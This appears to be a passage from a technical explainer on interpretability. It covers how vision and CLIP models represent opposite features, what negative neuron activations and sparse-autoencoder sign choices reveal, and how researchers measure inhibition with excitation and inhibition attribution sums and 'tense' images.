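Which features share a line depends partly on which ones occur together. When the researchers made sets of features that could only be present one at a time, the features in a set tended to overlap in the networks, especially with opposite signs. In a vision model, a coral reef and a traffic light would be good candidates for sharing a line, because they rarely appear together and so would rarely interfere with each other.

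True opposites exclude each other, since the same edge can't be both light above dark and dark above light. But two things that aren't opposites may also seldom appear in the same place, so finding two things at opposite ends of a line is weak evidence that the network represents them as opposites.

### Why a ReLU unit can't store two features this way

The scheme works only if h reaches later units with its sign intact. A later unit with a positive weight on h can then respond to the first feature, and one with a negative weight can respond to the second. If h goes through a ReLU first, an input that contains only the second feature gives 0, the same as an input that contains neither. Keeping the second feature would take another unit that computes max(−h, 0), so the network would need two units for two features and save none.

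A direction that combines several ReLU units can represent a pair of opposite features if the units' normal outputs are well above zero. For example, if two units normally output 5 each, one feature can move them to 7 and 3, and its opposite can move them to 3 and 7. Similarly, when Elhage and colleagues gave a network a ReLU on its hidden layer and a trainable bias, training made all the biases positive, and the neurons then behaved as though the ReLU weren't there. Such pairs are less likely in units such as the curve detectors, which output 0 for most inputs. The running sum inside a transformer has no ReLU on it, so it is a more natural place to find them.

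Superposition can still leave a single ReLU unit with a negative end unrelated to its positive end, because networks use negative weights to reduce interference between features. Elhage and colleagues trained absolute-value networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, and found that some neurons handled two features unequally. For example, such a neuron could compute max(2x₁ − x₂/2, 0) and feed the output for x₁ through a weight of 1/2 and the output for x₂ through a weight of 2.

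If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron outputs 2. This adds 1 to the output for x₁, which is correct, and 4 to the output for x₂, which should be 0. Another neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting the output for x₂ in exactly this situation. If that neuron subtracts 5, for example, the output for x₂ is −1 before its ReLU and 0 after it.

A researcher searching for the input that lowers this output most might well find x₁. The two features are independent in the data and are connected only by a shared neuron. Cancelling the unwanted 4 exactly would work equally well, but overshooting does no harm because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

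It is not known how often this happens in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but they are much less sure that the neat geometry of their small networks appears there too.

### One dictionary entry for each end, or one for both

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders, because they add up dictionary directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the most common designs, the coefficients can't be negative, so a line with something meaningful at each end needs two dictionary entries, one for a direction d and another close to −d, which count as separate features.

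Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that forbidding negative coefficients splits up concepts that belong together. They show that the usual designs each amount to one step of a standard method for finding sparse combinations, plus a rule against negative coefficients. TopK, a common design, keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to 0. Their alternative, AbsTopK, drops the rule and keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, with their signs. From the coefficients 3, −5, 1 and 2 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, and AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

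AbsTopK was tested on four language models. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". AbsTopK also reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than two non-negative designs did at most of the sparsity levels tested.

A later test is less favourable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained both designs on DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels, on the small language model Pythia-160M, and on artificial data made by combining known directions with coefficients of either sign. Each autoencoder had 4,096 directions and kept 40 coefficients. The table gives the reconstruction error and the similarity between dictionaries from separate training runs, where 1 means identical.

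| Data | TopK error | AbsTopK error | TopK similarity | AbsTopK similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK was far better on the artificial data, where half the coefficients were negative. On both real models it gave more repeatable dictionaries but slightly worse reconstructions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their result disagrees with the earlier one.

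Every non-negative combination is also a valid signed one, so training must have failed to find a better solution that was available to the signed dictionary. But if most directions in DINOv2 had a meaningful feature at each end, a signed dictionary would hold nearly twice as many features, which would probably outweigh some difficulty in training. So it is more likely that most directions there have a meaningful positive end and little that is meaningful at the negative end.

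*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary of concepts for DINO in which a small but significant number of pairs of concepts point in almost exactly opposite directions. Many of these pairs are recognizable opposites, such as left and right or white and black. So opposite ends occur in a modern vision model, well beyond the edge detectors of a first layer, but in a minority of directions.

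AbsTopK keeps the same number of coefficients for every input, simple or complicated. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead gives each feature two learned thresholds, one above zero and one below, and discards only the values between them. Inputs can then use different numbers of features, and a feature's two thresholds can be different distances from zero.

The choice of design affects which images are worth making. With a signed code, both positive and negative coefficients are meaningful, so a researcher should make the minimized image as well as the maximized one. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary, and Nelson and colleagues treat two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the signs and order of their directions. With a non-negative code, a coefficient of 0 means the feature is absent, and coefficients can't be negative. For a feature with direction d,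 the researcher should then search the dictionary for an entry close to −d and maximize that one. If there isn't one, the image that minimizes d shows something that the autoencoder hasn't treated as a separate feature.

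## What drives CLIP neurons negative

Beyond the first few layers of InceptionV1, the image that most lowers a unit's activation often has no visible connection to the one that most raises it. In the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet models, neurons respond to people, places, holidays and moods, and what lowers a neuron most can again look like the opposite of what raises it most, this time in meaning. Goh and colleagues report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that what inhibits these neurons most "could be seen, in a very abstract way, as their opposite".

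They give no count to support this. They judged 76 percent of the sampled neurons interpretable, classed 18 percent as polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and did not yet understand the other 6 percent. But their first look at each neuron relied on the optimized images, photographs and written words that activated it most, so these percentages describe the neurons' positive ends. They published detailed evidence on the negative ends of three of the roughly 2,560 neurons in that layer of RN50-x4.

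### The Donald Trump neuron

Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, effigies and caricatures of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

The researchers split the span between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into bands of equal width and drew the same number of images from each, about 650 in total. Filling a neuron's outermost bands can require checking millions of images. A labeller looked through the 650 images and chose categories, then sorted the images without seeing their activations. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump.

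This method shows what images at a given activation contain, but not which activations most images of Trump produce, because activations cluster around zero and become roughly exponentially rarer further out. If a few of every thousand images near zero were of Trump, they would be hard to notice among the others.

The researchers therefore also chose people first and then measured the activations. They searched Google Images for eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", removed photographs without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. The medians run from Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King Jr. at one end, through Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Adolf Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Steve Bannon and Mike Pence, to Trump at the other. Since all the searches were for the same kind of scene, the differences probably come mostly from who is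 speaking.

The images with the most negative activations showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as King, and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues were surprised that images about Black and gay rights consistently gave strong negative values, but only four of the labelled images fell into that category, so they ran a further test. They searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each term before looking at any activations.

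These images gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. A picture of several Black teenagers raising their fists gave −2.5, while rainbow flags and photographs of King consistently gave −4 or lower. So within this group, more specific symbols gave lower activations. Even the lowest values are much closer to zero than those for images of Trump, which can exceed 30.

### Two more neurons

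Goh and colleagues call another unit a "mental illness" neuron. Words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy" activate it, as do insults such as "psycho", and it responds more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces. Exercise, sports and music events produced its most negative activations. Travel photos and photos with pets also often gave negative values.

The third neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Using more than 400 labelled images, the researchers found that its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, including web domains and phone companies. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. The researchers suggest that any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. They call this a change of regime, the first clear one they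 had seen in a neuron they studied closely.

This neuron's activation was negative for symbols of other countries, such as the British flag and the Tesla logo, and for people not of African descent. But many of its strongest negative activations came from military vehicles and handguns. The kinds of images on the negative side may therefore also change with activation strength. Someone who saw only the images with the lowest activations might conclude that the neuron mainly contrasts with weapons, when most of its negative images could be about other countries.

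### Opposite in what sense?

The mental illness neuron's highest and lowest images come closest to being opposites. The highest suggest low mood and the lowest suggest good mood, so both could fit on a single scale, like the "positive vs. negative sentiment" axis that Zhu and colleagues use as an example of a two-ended concept. But the two groups also differ in other ways, since pictures of sport and concerts often show crowds outdoors, while pictures about depression often show text or one person alone.

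The Trump neuron is harder to fit to a scale. Rainbow flags and civil rights activists could count as Trump's political opposites, at least to many people who write captions, but Fortnite has no obvious place on a political scale. Hillary Clinton, his opponent in the 2016 election, is near his end of the chart, above Ted Cruz, a senator from his own party. She should be much lower if the neuron measured political agreement with Trump.

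Handguns aren't the opposite of Ghana in any ordinary sense, but Goh and colleagues suggest that the neuron may have learned an "anti-association", because Ghana ranks as more peaceful than most African countries. That is possible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the images. If the lowest images had shown snow or skyscrapers, an explanation based on climate or wealth would have seemed just as plausible. To test whether a neuron has an opposite, researchers should have people write down the opposite they expect before anyone looks at the lowest images.

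It is unclear what drives some neurons negative, because the things they respond to have no common opposite. One neuron responds to both actors and velociraptors, and another to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

### Subjects that captions rarely join

A simpler explanation is that web captions rarely mention these subjects together. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, with a loss that penalizes high scores for every mismatched picture and caption in a batch. A batch of 1,000 pairs has 999,000 mismatches, and some of them pair a picture of a rainbow flag with a caption about Trump.

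The ideal score for an image x and a caption y under this loss is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if unrelated. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) gives this result for CLIP's symmetric loss, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives it for two related losses.

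PMI can also be calculated for a pair of subjects. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions Trump and one in 1,000 mentions rainbow flags. If the subjects were unrelated, about 400 of the 400 million captions would mention both. If only 40 do, the PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If 4,000 do, it is about +2.3. PMI is negative whenever two subjects appear together less often than chance would predict, even if they aren't opposites.

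Clinton's position fits this explanation well, since captions from those years would often have named her and Trump together. Fortnite fits too, if few captions about the game mention him. King and Mandela fit both explanations, so they don't help decide which is right.

But the mathematics applies to scores for whole images and captions, not to single neurons. It is also only approximate for real models because, as *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) explains, a score computed from vectors with a limited number of dimensions can't always match the PMI exactly. Rarity doesn't explain why these images give such low values either. Captions about spoons also rarely mention Trump, and the loss only requires a neuron to stay off for spoons.

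Some images may drive the neuron very low because they share features with pictures of Trump. A photograph of King may show a man in a suit at a microphone, and a gay rights march may have flags, slogans and a crowd. If features like these raise the neuron's value, training may have produced strong negative contributions to outweigh them. The images with the lowest values would then be ones that resemble pictures of Trump but need different captions. No one seems to have tested this for the Trump neuron.

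Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the PMI for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset built to resemble CLIP's private one. They then generated 200,000 images that each combined an ImageNet class with something else, and had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identify the class. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97), and it was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 percent of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5 percent with the highest.

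Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of the image. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), and the gap was 10 points. So an object that rarely shares a caption with the main one can make the main one harder for CLIP to recognize. This makes the caption explanation more plausible, but they measured classification accuracy, not neuron activations. A direct test would compare a neuron's activation for each subject with the PMI between that subject and the neuron's own subject, and check whether people's ratings of "oppositeness" predict anything beyond PMI.

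### How much twenty images can support

The follow-up searches are better evidence than the four original images because the researchers chose the search terms first and didn't select images by activation. If all 20 images gave negative values, as the reported range implies, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of images from such searches would too. That calculation assumes the 20 images are independent, but images from one search often show the same flag or the same few people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

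The test had no comparison group, such as twenty images for "gardening" or "video games", so it doesn't show whether −4 is unusual or whether many unrelated subjects give similar values. Activations cluster around zero, so most photographs are unlikely to lie near −4, but images of many subjects other than civil rights and LGBT topics still might.

The images also can't show which part of a picture lowers the neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept only if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation. Rainbow flags often appear with crowds, streets and bright colours, and any of these might contribute. Pasting a flag into a photograph of Trump, much as Qu and Xie pasted objects into their photographs, would come closer to meeting this definition.

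In one neuron, two subjects chosen in advance gave clearly negative values. This doesn't establish a tendency across thousands of neurons, especially as the researchers probably picked the three neurons for being interesting. According to the article's credits, Nick Cammarata found that negative values before the ReLU are "often interpretable", which is a weaker claim than that they show opposites.

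### What the next layer receives

In CLIP's ResNets, each block adds a change to its input and then applies a ReLU. The last block's input has already passed through a ReLU, so it can't be negative. A strongly negative value before the final ReLU must therefore come from the last block's change, which has to be negative and larger in magnitude than the input.

The last block's ReLU then removes the negative values. It acts at each place in the image separately, so an image whose average activation is negative can still pass on a positive value from one corner. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes the attention layer that follows. Each of its parallel heads takes weighted averages over the places in the image and multiplies them by its own weights. The layer sums the results into the vector that CLIP compares with captions.

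As with the curve detectors, other neurons have to carry the information that an image shows a rainbow flag. But an active neuron can lower a caption's score, because the weights after it can be negative.

Goh and colleagues' "emotion equations" describe the neurons that contribute most to captions such as "I am feeling jealous". Jealousy is roughly success plus grumpy, boredom is relaxed plus grumpy, and intimacy is a soft smile plus a heart, minus sick. The minus sign means that the score for the intimacy caption falls when the "sick" neuron is active, not that the neuron has a negative value.

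They found these combinations by fitting a sparse classifier to the weights for three phrasings of each emotion, then removing some neurons by hand. As a check, they raised the activation of the top neuron in each equation on a blank image, and the caption's score went up. Of the six equations they spell out in words, only the one for intimacy has a minus sign, in front of "sick". They don't report the corresponding check for that neuron, which would be to raise its activation and see whether the score for intimacy falls.

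### Plus and minus signs in later work

More recent methods describe a neuron's effect on CLIP's output with signed lists of words. The words with minus signs describe the neuron's effect when it is active, not what drives it negative.

Bu and Gandelsman split each last-layer neuron's contribution by attention head. The contribution of a neuron through one head is a fixed vector multiplied by the sum, over the image, of the activation times the attention weight. Activations and attention weights can't be negative, so apart from a constant term for position, each neuron–head pair can push the output in only one direction. A neuron's total contribution can change direction, because its contributions through different heads point in different directions. In the RN50x16 model, using one direction for each neuron–head pair left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7 percent, while using one direction for each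 neuron reduced it to 66.9 percent. So a neuron may raise a caption's score in one image and lower it in another, depending on which heads attend to it.

The label for a pair comes from approximating its direction as a weighted sum of the vectors for 64 common English words. One pair that responds to butterflies on clothing gets "butterfly" (+2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (+0.91). Roses aren't really the opposite of butterflies, so the minus sign may come from the fitting. The vectors for related words overlap, so a negative weight on one can correct for too much weight on another.

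For example, suppose words A and B are vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.8, and a direction has a dot product of 0.9 with A and 0.6 with B. The combination of A and B that best approximates the direction is 1.17A − 0.33B, so B gets a negative weight even though its dot product with the direction is positive.

The same caution applies to CLIP's Vision Transformers. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured how each neuron affects the output through later attention layers, because its direct effect is negligible and removing it reveals little when other neurons compensate. They found that for a typical neuron, this effect matters for fewer than 2 percent of images and lies mostly along one direction, which they described with 128 texts. The table shows some of the top texts for three neurons in one layer of ViT-B-32.

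| Neuron | Texts with a plus sign | Texts with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes, "frost" | A bucket in a construction site |
| 391 | A traditional wooden sled, "cedar" | A syringe and a surgical mask, "swelling" |
| 2137 | A lime garnish, "refreshments" | Lifeboat equipment |

Snow and a construction bucket are not obvious opposites. For another neuron, 974, even the signs changed with the type of text. When the researchers used full descriptions, a photograph of a race got a minus sign and a hammerhead shark got a plus sign, but when they used single words, "races" got a plus sign and "dolphin" a minus sign. Overlap between texts could cause this. So could their use of principal component analysis to find the direction, since the method has no natural way to choose between a direction and its reverse.

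Gandelsman and colleagues also used the signed lists in a way that avoids the second problem. To find words that might make CLIP confuse two classes, they multiplied each word's weight in a neuron's list by that neuron's effect on the choice between the classes. Reversing the neuron's direction changes the sign of both numbers, so the product stays the same. They gave the resulting words to a language model, which wrote captions for an image generator. CLIP classified about 23% of the generated dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when they used random neurons. For ships classified as trucks, the figures were 5.7% and 0%.

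The signed lists therefore predict some of what an active neuron does to the output, but they don't show what turns it off. Gandelsman and colleagues also left out effects between neurons. They suspect that these effects weakened some of their attacks, because a neuron that pushes towards "dog" may stay inactive when another is pushing towards "frog".

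## What inhibition does inside the network

Hamblin and colleagues object to minimized images because ReLU turns both −11 and −31 into zero. If later layers receive zero either way, the network gains nothing from making a unit very negative, and training puts no pressure on which images produce the unit's lowest values. The image with the lowest value may then be a poor guide to what the unit's negative weights are for.

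Their own answer is that inhibition keeps a unit from firing by mistake. Many images contain some of what excites a unit but not the thing it detects. On those images, the negative weights supply enough inhibition to cancel the excitation.

### Where a negative weight changes the output

The example unit from earlier sections, with weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, shows why the lowest image can miss this. In the table, E+ is the sum of the positive contributions to z, and E− is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. The last column gives the output with the −2 weight deleted.

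| What the image contains | Earlier outputs | E+ | E− | z | Output | Output without the −2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting pattern | 4, 0, 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exciting and inhibiting patterns | 4, 4, 2 | 7 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Inhibiting pattern | 0, 5, 0 | 0 | 10 | −11 | 0 | 0 |

The inhibitory weight changes what later layers receive only when the image contains both the exciting and the inhibiting pattern. The image with the lowest z contains only the inhibiting pattern, so the unit outputs zero with or without the weight.

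The calculus of training supports the same conclusion. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the earlier unit's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and that gradient is zero whenever the ReLU outputs zero. So an image can make the weight on an inhibitor more negative only if the inhibitor is active and the unit is firing anyway. Images that contain the inhibitor alone have no effect on the weight. (Two common training techniques complicate this a little. Weight decay shrinks all weights at every step, and batch normalization makes a unit's value on one image depend on the other images in the batch.)

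The lowest image is still meaningful. Because z is a weighted sum, an inhibitor that subtracts 8 from z in a crowded image also subtracts 8 in an empty one, and Hesse and colleagues report that patterns found by minimization also inhibit units when inserted into strongly activating photographs. But the optimizer may not find the inhibitors that are most useful to the network. It will usually find one with a weight of −5 that never appears beside the exciting pattern, and so is of no use to the network, rather than a very useful one with a weight of −2 that often appears beside it.

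A pre-activation well below zero also has some use. *Curve Detectors* reports that unit 379 of mixed3b has an average pre-activation of about −200 and fires in only 11 percent of cases. A unit at −200 needs far more stray excitation to fire by mistake than one at −2. But lowering the unit further has no benefit once the margin exceeds any excitation that stray patterns are likely to bring. Hamblin and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for the most negative values, which are the ones an optimizer reaches when minimizing the activation.

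### Why a network needs any negative weights

In the ImageNet models that Hamblin and colleagues examined, a slight majority of the weights are negative. This is weak evidence that inhibition is important, because researchers usually start training from random weights spread evenly around zero, so about half are negative before training. The count does show that training doesn't remove negative weights.

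A proof in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) gives a better reason. It covers networks whose weights are all zero or positive, with biases of any sign and a nonlinearity that never decreases. Raising any input to such a network can never lower the output, because the same is true of each layer.

A network whose output can't fall when an input rises can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises an input, but the correct answer falls from 1 to 0, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of the two, however large it is. Wang and colleagues also show that such networks can't pick out a class whose region is closed on all sides. For example, they can't reproduce a unit that responds to a medium amount of something and less to a large amount.

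The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh. It doesn't cover GELU, which dips below zero before it rises. It also asks for very little inhibition: flipping the sign of one weight in a network with three hidden units is enough for XOR. And a network can put all its inhibition in one layer. For inputs of 0 or 1,

XOR(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0)

so negative weights into the two hidden units suffice, and the weights out of them can be positive. The result explains why networks need some inhibition, even with plenty of neurons for every feature. It doesn't explain why half the weights are negative, or what any particular one does.

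In the conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) propose that a unit's exciting inputs alone would make it respond too broadly, and that a surround of inhibiting features narrows the response. They tested this theory with "virtual lesioning", which disables inhibitory connections in a trained network, much like deleting the −2 weight in the example. They report that the results support the theory, but the abstract gives no figures.

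### What the first InceptionV1 circuits showed

The idea that negative weights make a unit more selective is older than the work on tense images. Starting in 2018, a group of researchers tried to work out how InceptionV1's neurons are built by reading the weights between them. They called a group of connected neurons a circuit and a pattern that recurs across circuits a motif. According to the credits of *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, Gabriel Goh discovered the first motif, the use of negative weights for specialization.

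Curve detectors are the clearest example of inhibition. A curve detector in mixed3b takes input from each of the simpler curve detectors in mixed3a through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position. If the two detectors are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. If they are tuned to opposing orientations, the weights are negative at every point along the curve.

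These negative weights may remove the echoes, the weak responses to opposing curves, between mixed3a and mixed3b. Suppose an opposing curve produces a response of 1 in the mixed3a detector that matches the unit's orientation and 4 in the detector for the opposing orientation. With weights of 1 and −1, the contributions sum to −3, so the weak response disappears.

A circuit for dog heads has two pathways, one that detects heads facing left and one that detects heads facing right. Over three layers each pathway inhibits the other, and units in a later layer then respond to heads facing either way. The circuit somewhat resembles XOR, since evidence for both directions at once counts against a head. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find it, because a network could simply detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

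Other units depend almost entirely on inhibition. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are negative and come from colour detectors, so these units are on unless some colour turns them off. This is an example of what Hesse and colleagues call encoded absence. An image that lowers the value of such a unit shows the features whose absence it encodes, and the objection from ReLU is much weaker.

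People who read weights by hand may see what they hope to find, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also tested their description of a circuit by rebuilding it. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that their account of the whole circuit is roughly right. To measure how much the negative weights contribute, they would have had to compare this network with a hand-built version that lacked them.

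### Splitting one value into two sums

Weights stay the same from image to image, but what they contribute depends on the image. To see inhibition at work on a particular photograph, Hamblin and colleagues use an attribution method called gradient times activation. For each output hᵢ of an earlier layer, the attribution is

Aᵢ = hᵢ · ∂z/∂hᵢ

The gradient gives how much z would change for a small change in hᵢ, and multiplying by hᵢ estimates what that output contributes in total. They then add up the positive and negative attributions separately:

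E+ = Σ max(Aᵢ, 0)

E− = Σ max(−Aᵢ, 0)

If the earlier layer is directly before the unit, the gradient is the weight wᵢ, so Aᵢ = wᵢhᵢ and E+ − E− equals z − b exactly. The table above shows this case, where the difference is always one more than z. If the layer is further back, the difference also leaves out the biases of every active unit in between. Different units are active on different images, so the missing amount varies from image to image.

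Hamblin and colleagues found that the difference still tracks the unit's value well between hidden layers. It fails when they take attributions from the pixels, and also in networks with batch normalization.

The formula partly explains why. Attributions at the pixels leave out the biases of every layer below the unit. Also, preprocessing usually turns a mid-grey pixel into a value near zero, so the pixel gets almost no attribution even if the unit responds to grey areas. Batch normalization subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, both fixed once training ends. If a unit's value is 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the result is (12 − 10) / 2 = 1. The gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 12 = 6. The other −5 comes from subtracting the average and is not attributed to any input.

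The split into E+ and E− also depends on which earlier layer the researcher chooses. Suppose one output in a much earlier layer raises the unit by 5 through one route and lowers it by 5 through another. At the layer just before the unit, E+ = 5 and E− = 5. At the much earlier layer, the two effects cancel before the split by sign, so both sums are 0. A claim that an image strongly inhibits a unit should therefore include the layer used for the measurement.

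### Images that excite and inhibit at once

The two sums can distinguish images that have the same z. A patch of plain sky may give unit 379 almost no excitation or inhibition, while another patch may give it a lot of both, and the two patches can still have the same z.

Hamblin and colleagues call images with a large E+ and a large E− maximally tense, and argue that these are the ones to study. An image with a high E+ and a low E− shows what the unit detects. Minimization finds images with a high E− and a low E+, where the inhibition prevents nothing because the unit would not have fired strongly anyway. When both are large, the unit would have fired strongly without the inhibition.

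Ranking images by the total of the two sums, E+ and E−, favours one-sided images. An image with E+ = 14 and E− = 1 scores 15, while one with 7 and 7 scores 14. Ranking by the smaller sum avoids this, because the first image then scores 1 and the second scores 7.

In a tense image for mixed3b:379, the excitation comes from a curve in the orientation the unit prefers. In some of these images, the inhibition comes from elsewhere in the patch, such as a curve facing the wrong way, so the patch contains good evidence both for and against the unit's curve. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place. This can happen because a layer has many channels at every position, so several detectors can be active at one point, some with positive weights to the unit and some with negative ones.

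Inhibition is easy to miss by eye when it comes from the same place as excitation. A viewer can cover an opposing curve in another corner of a photograph and imagine the patch without it, but covering a small region that both excites and inhibits the unit removes both effects. A heat map that sums the attributions at each position also combines the two effects, so a region contributing +7 and −7 looks as blank as one contributing nothing.

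### Drawing the two halves separately

To separate excitation from inhibition, Hamblin and colleagues make one picture of everything in an image that excites the unit and another of everything that inhibits it. They call these attribution inversions. An earlier version, in *Curve Detectors*, optimized an image to match the absolute values of the attributions to unit 379. The resulting drawing showed every curve that mattered, including faint ones that Nick Cammarata had missed when he labelled the photographs by hand. But absolute values discard the sign, so the drawing mixes curves that raised the unit's activation with curves that lowered it.

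An inversion keeps them apart:

1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the attribution of every channel at every position in an earlier layer.
2. Keep the positive attributions and set the rest to zero.
3. Optimize an image so that the earlier layer's response points in the direction of that list.
4. Do the same with the sizes of the negative attributions.

Each attribution multiplies the earlier output by its effect on the unit, so it is zero for features that are in the photograph but don't affect the unit, and for features that would affect it strongly but aren't in the photograph. The remaining attributions identify the features in this image that affect the unit.

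In a related technique, feature accentuation, the optimizer starts from the photograph instead of noise and exaggerates what affects a chosen target, while staying close to the original. The exaggerated parts stay where they were in the photograph, so a viewer can match them to real objects. Both techniques illustrate an attribution, which is a calculation about the network's response to one image. Removing the inhibiting object from the photograph and measuring z again is a separate test.

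A single image shows one way to inhibit a unit, and there may be many. The attribution atlas is meant to show them all. It adapts the activation atlas of Carter and colleagues, which maps the responses of a whole layer. To build an attribution atlas for one unit, researchers collect attribution vectors from many images, place similar vectors near each other on a flat map, divide the map into cells, average the vectors in each cell, and optimize a picture for each average. Neighbouring pictures show similar reasons for the unit's value. Two images of different objects can land in the same cell if the unit uses the same features in both.

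The atlas for unit 9 of mixed3b, which covers the various ways images inhibit the unit, shows that "low frequencies" is a misleading summary of what inhibits it. Low frequencies are areas where brightness and colour change slowly, as in a blurred background. The unit's most negative images alone suggest that these areas inhibit it, so the extra work of making an atlas can be worthwhile.

The atlas also has drawbacks. Averaging the vectors in a cell can blend two different reasons for inhibition into a picture that fits neither, and every cell takes up the same space whether it represents thousands of photographs or a handful. The atlas is better for finding a second inhibitor than for measuring its importance.

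### Tension without a reason

A large E+ and a large E− don't always mean that one thing in the image excites the unit and another inhibits it, because superposition can produce the same pattern. Hamblin and colleagues consider this a serious problem for their method.

Suppose a unit reads three earlier neurons with weights 2, −2 and 1, and an unrelated feature makes them output 3, 3 and 0. The contributions are 6, −6 and 0, so E+ and E− are both 6. The feature has no net effect on the unit, and nothing in the picture is evidence for or against it. The unit looks tense only because the neuron-by-neuron split divides one feature into a positive and a negative contribution.

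When many earlier neurons are active, nearly every unit receives strong excitation and inhibition that mostly cancel. If 400 earlier neurons each output 1 and the weights are 1 or −1 at random, a unit's excitation E+ and inhibition E− are each around 200, while their difference z is typically within about 20 of zero. Any image that makes the earlier layer very active will then look tense for every unit that takes input from it.

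In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A later dog unit that reads those neurons gets some excitation from every car, which something else has to cancel. The dog unit's tense images might therefore include cars, even though cars and dogs are linked only by sharing neurons.

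Hamblin and colleagues use two small tasks to separate inhibition that the task requires from inhibition that arises because features share neurons. One is the absolute-value task of Elhage and colleagues, in which each output can be computed by adding two neurons, without inhibition. Inhibition still appears when the network has more features than neurons. In the example described earlier, a shared neuron wrongly adds 4 to an output and another neuron subtracts 5, so the output has E+ = 4 and E− = 5 on an input unrelated to it.

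The other task is XOR, where inhibition is necessary even if every feature has its own neurons. One solution for inputs of 0 or 1 is

XOR(a, b) = max(a + b, 0) − 2·max(a + b − 1, 0)

| a, b | E+ at the output | E− at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The input (1, 1) is tense because the function itself requires it, and examining that input correctly shows that a and b together cancel out in the output. In the absolute-value network, the tense input reveals only which features share a neuron. Yet E+ and E− look alike in both cases, and deleting the negative weight would make the output wrong in either one.

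Because the sums can't distinguish required inhibition from general interference, Hamblin and colleagues add a uniqueness score, U, which rates how specific a unit's tension is to that unit. A required inhibitor should affect only one or a few units, while general interference makes the same images tense for many. For example, listing the 20 tensest images for each unit in a layer of 500 gives 10,000 different images if the lists never overlap, but only 20 if every list is the same.

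U drops in the deep layers. The tense images of a unit in mixed3b are therefore better evidence about that unit than those of a unit in mixed5a, where much of the tension may be interference. But a low U could have a harmless cause, because deep units often detect related things, such as breeds of dog, and a crowded photograph might contain real evidence for and against many of them at once.

### Negative weights that nothing depends on

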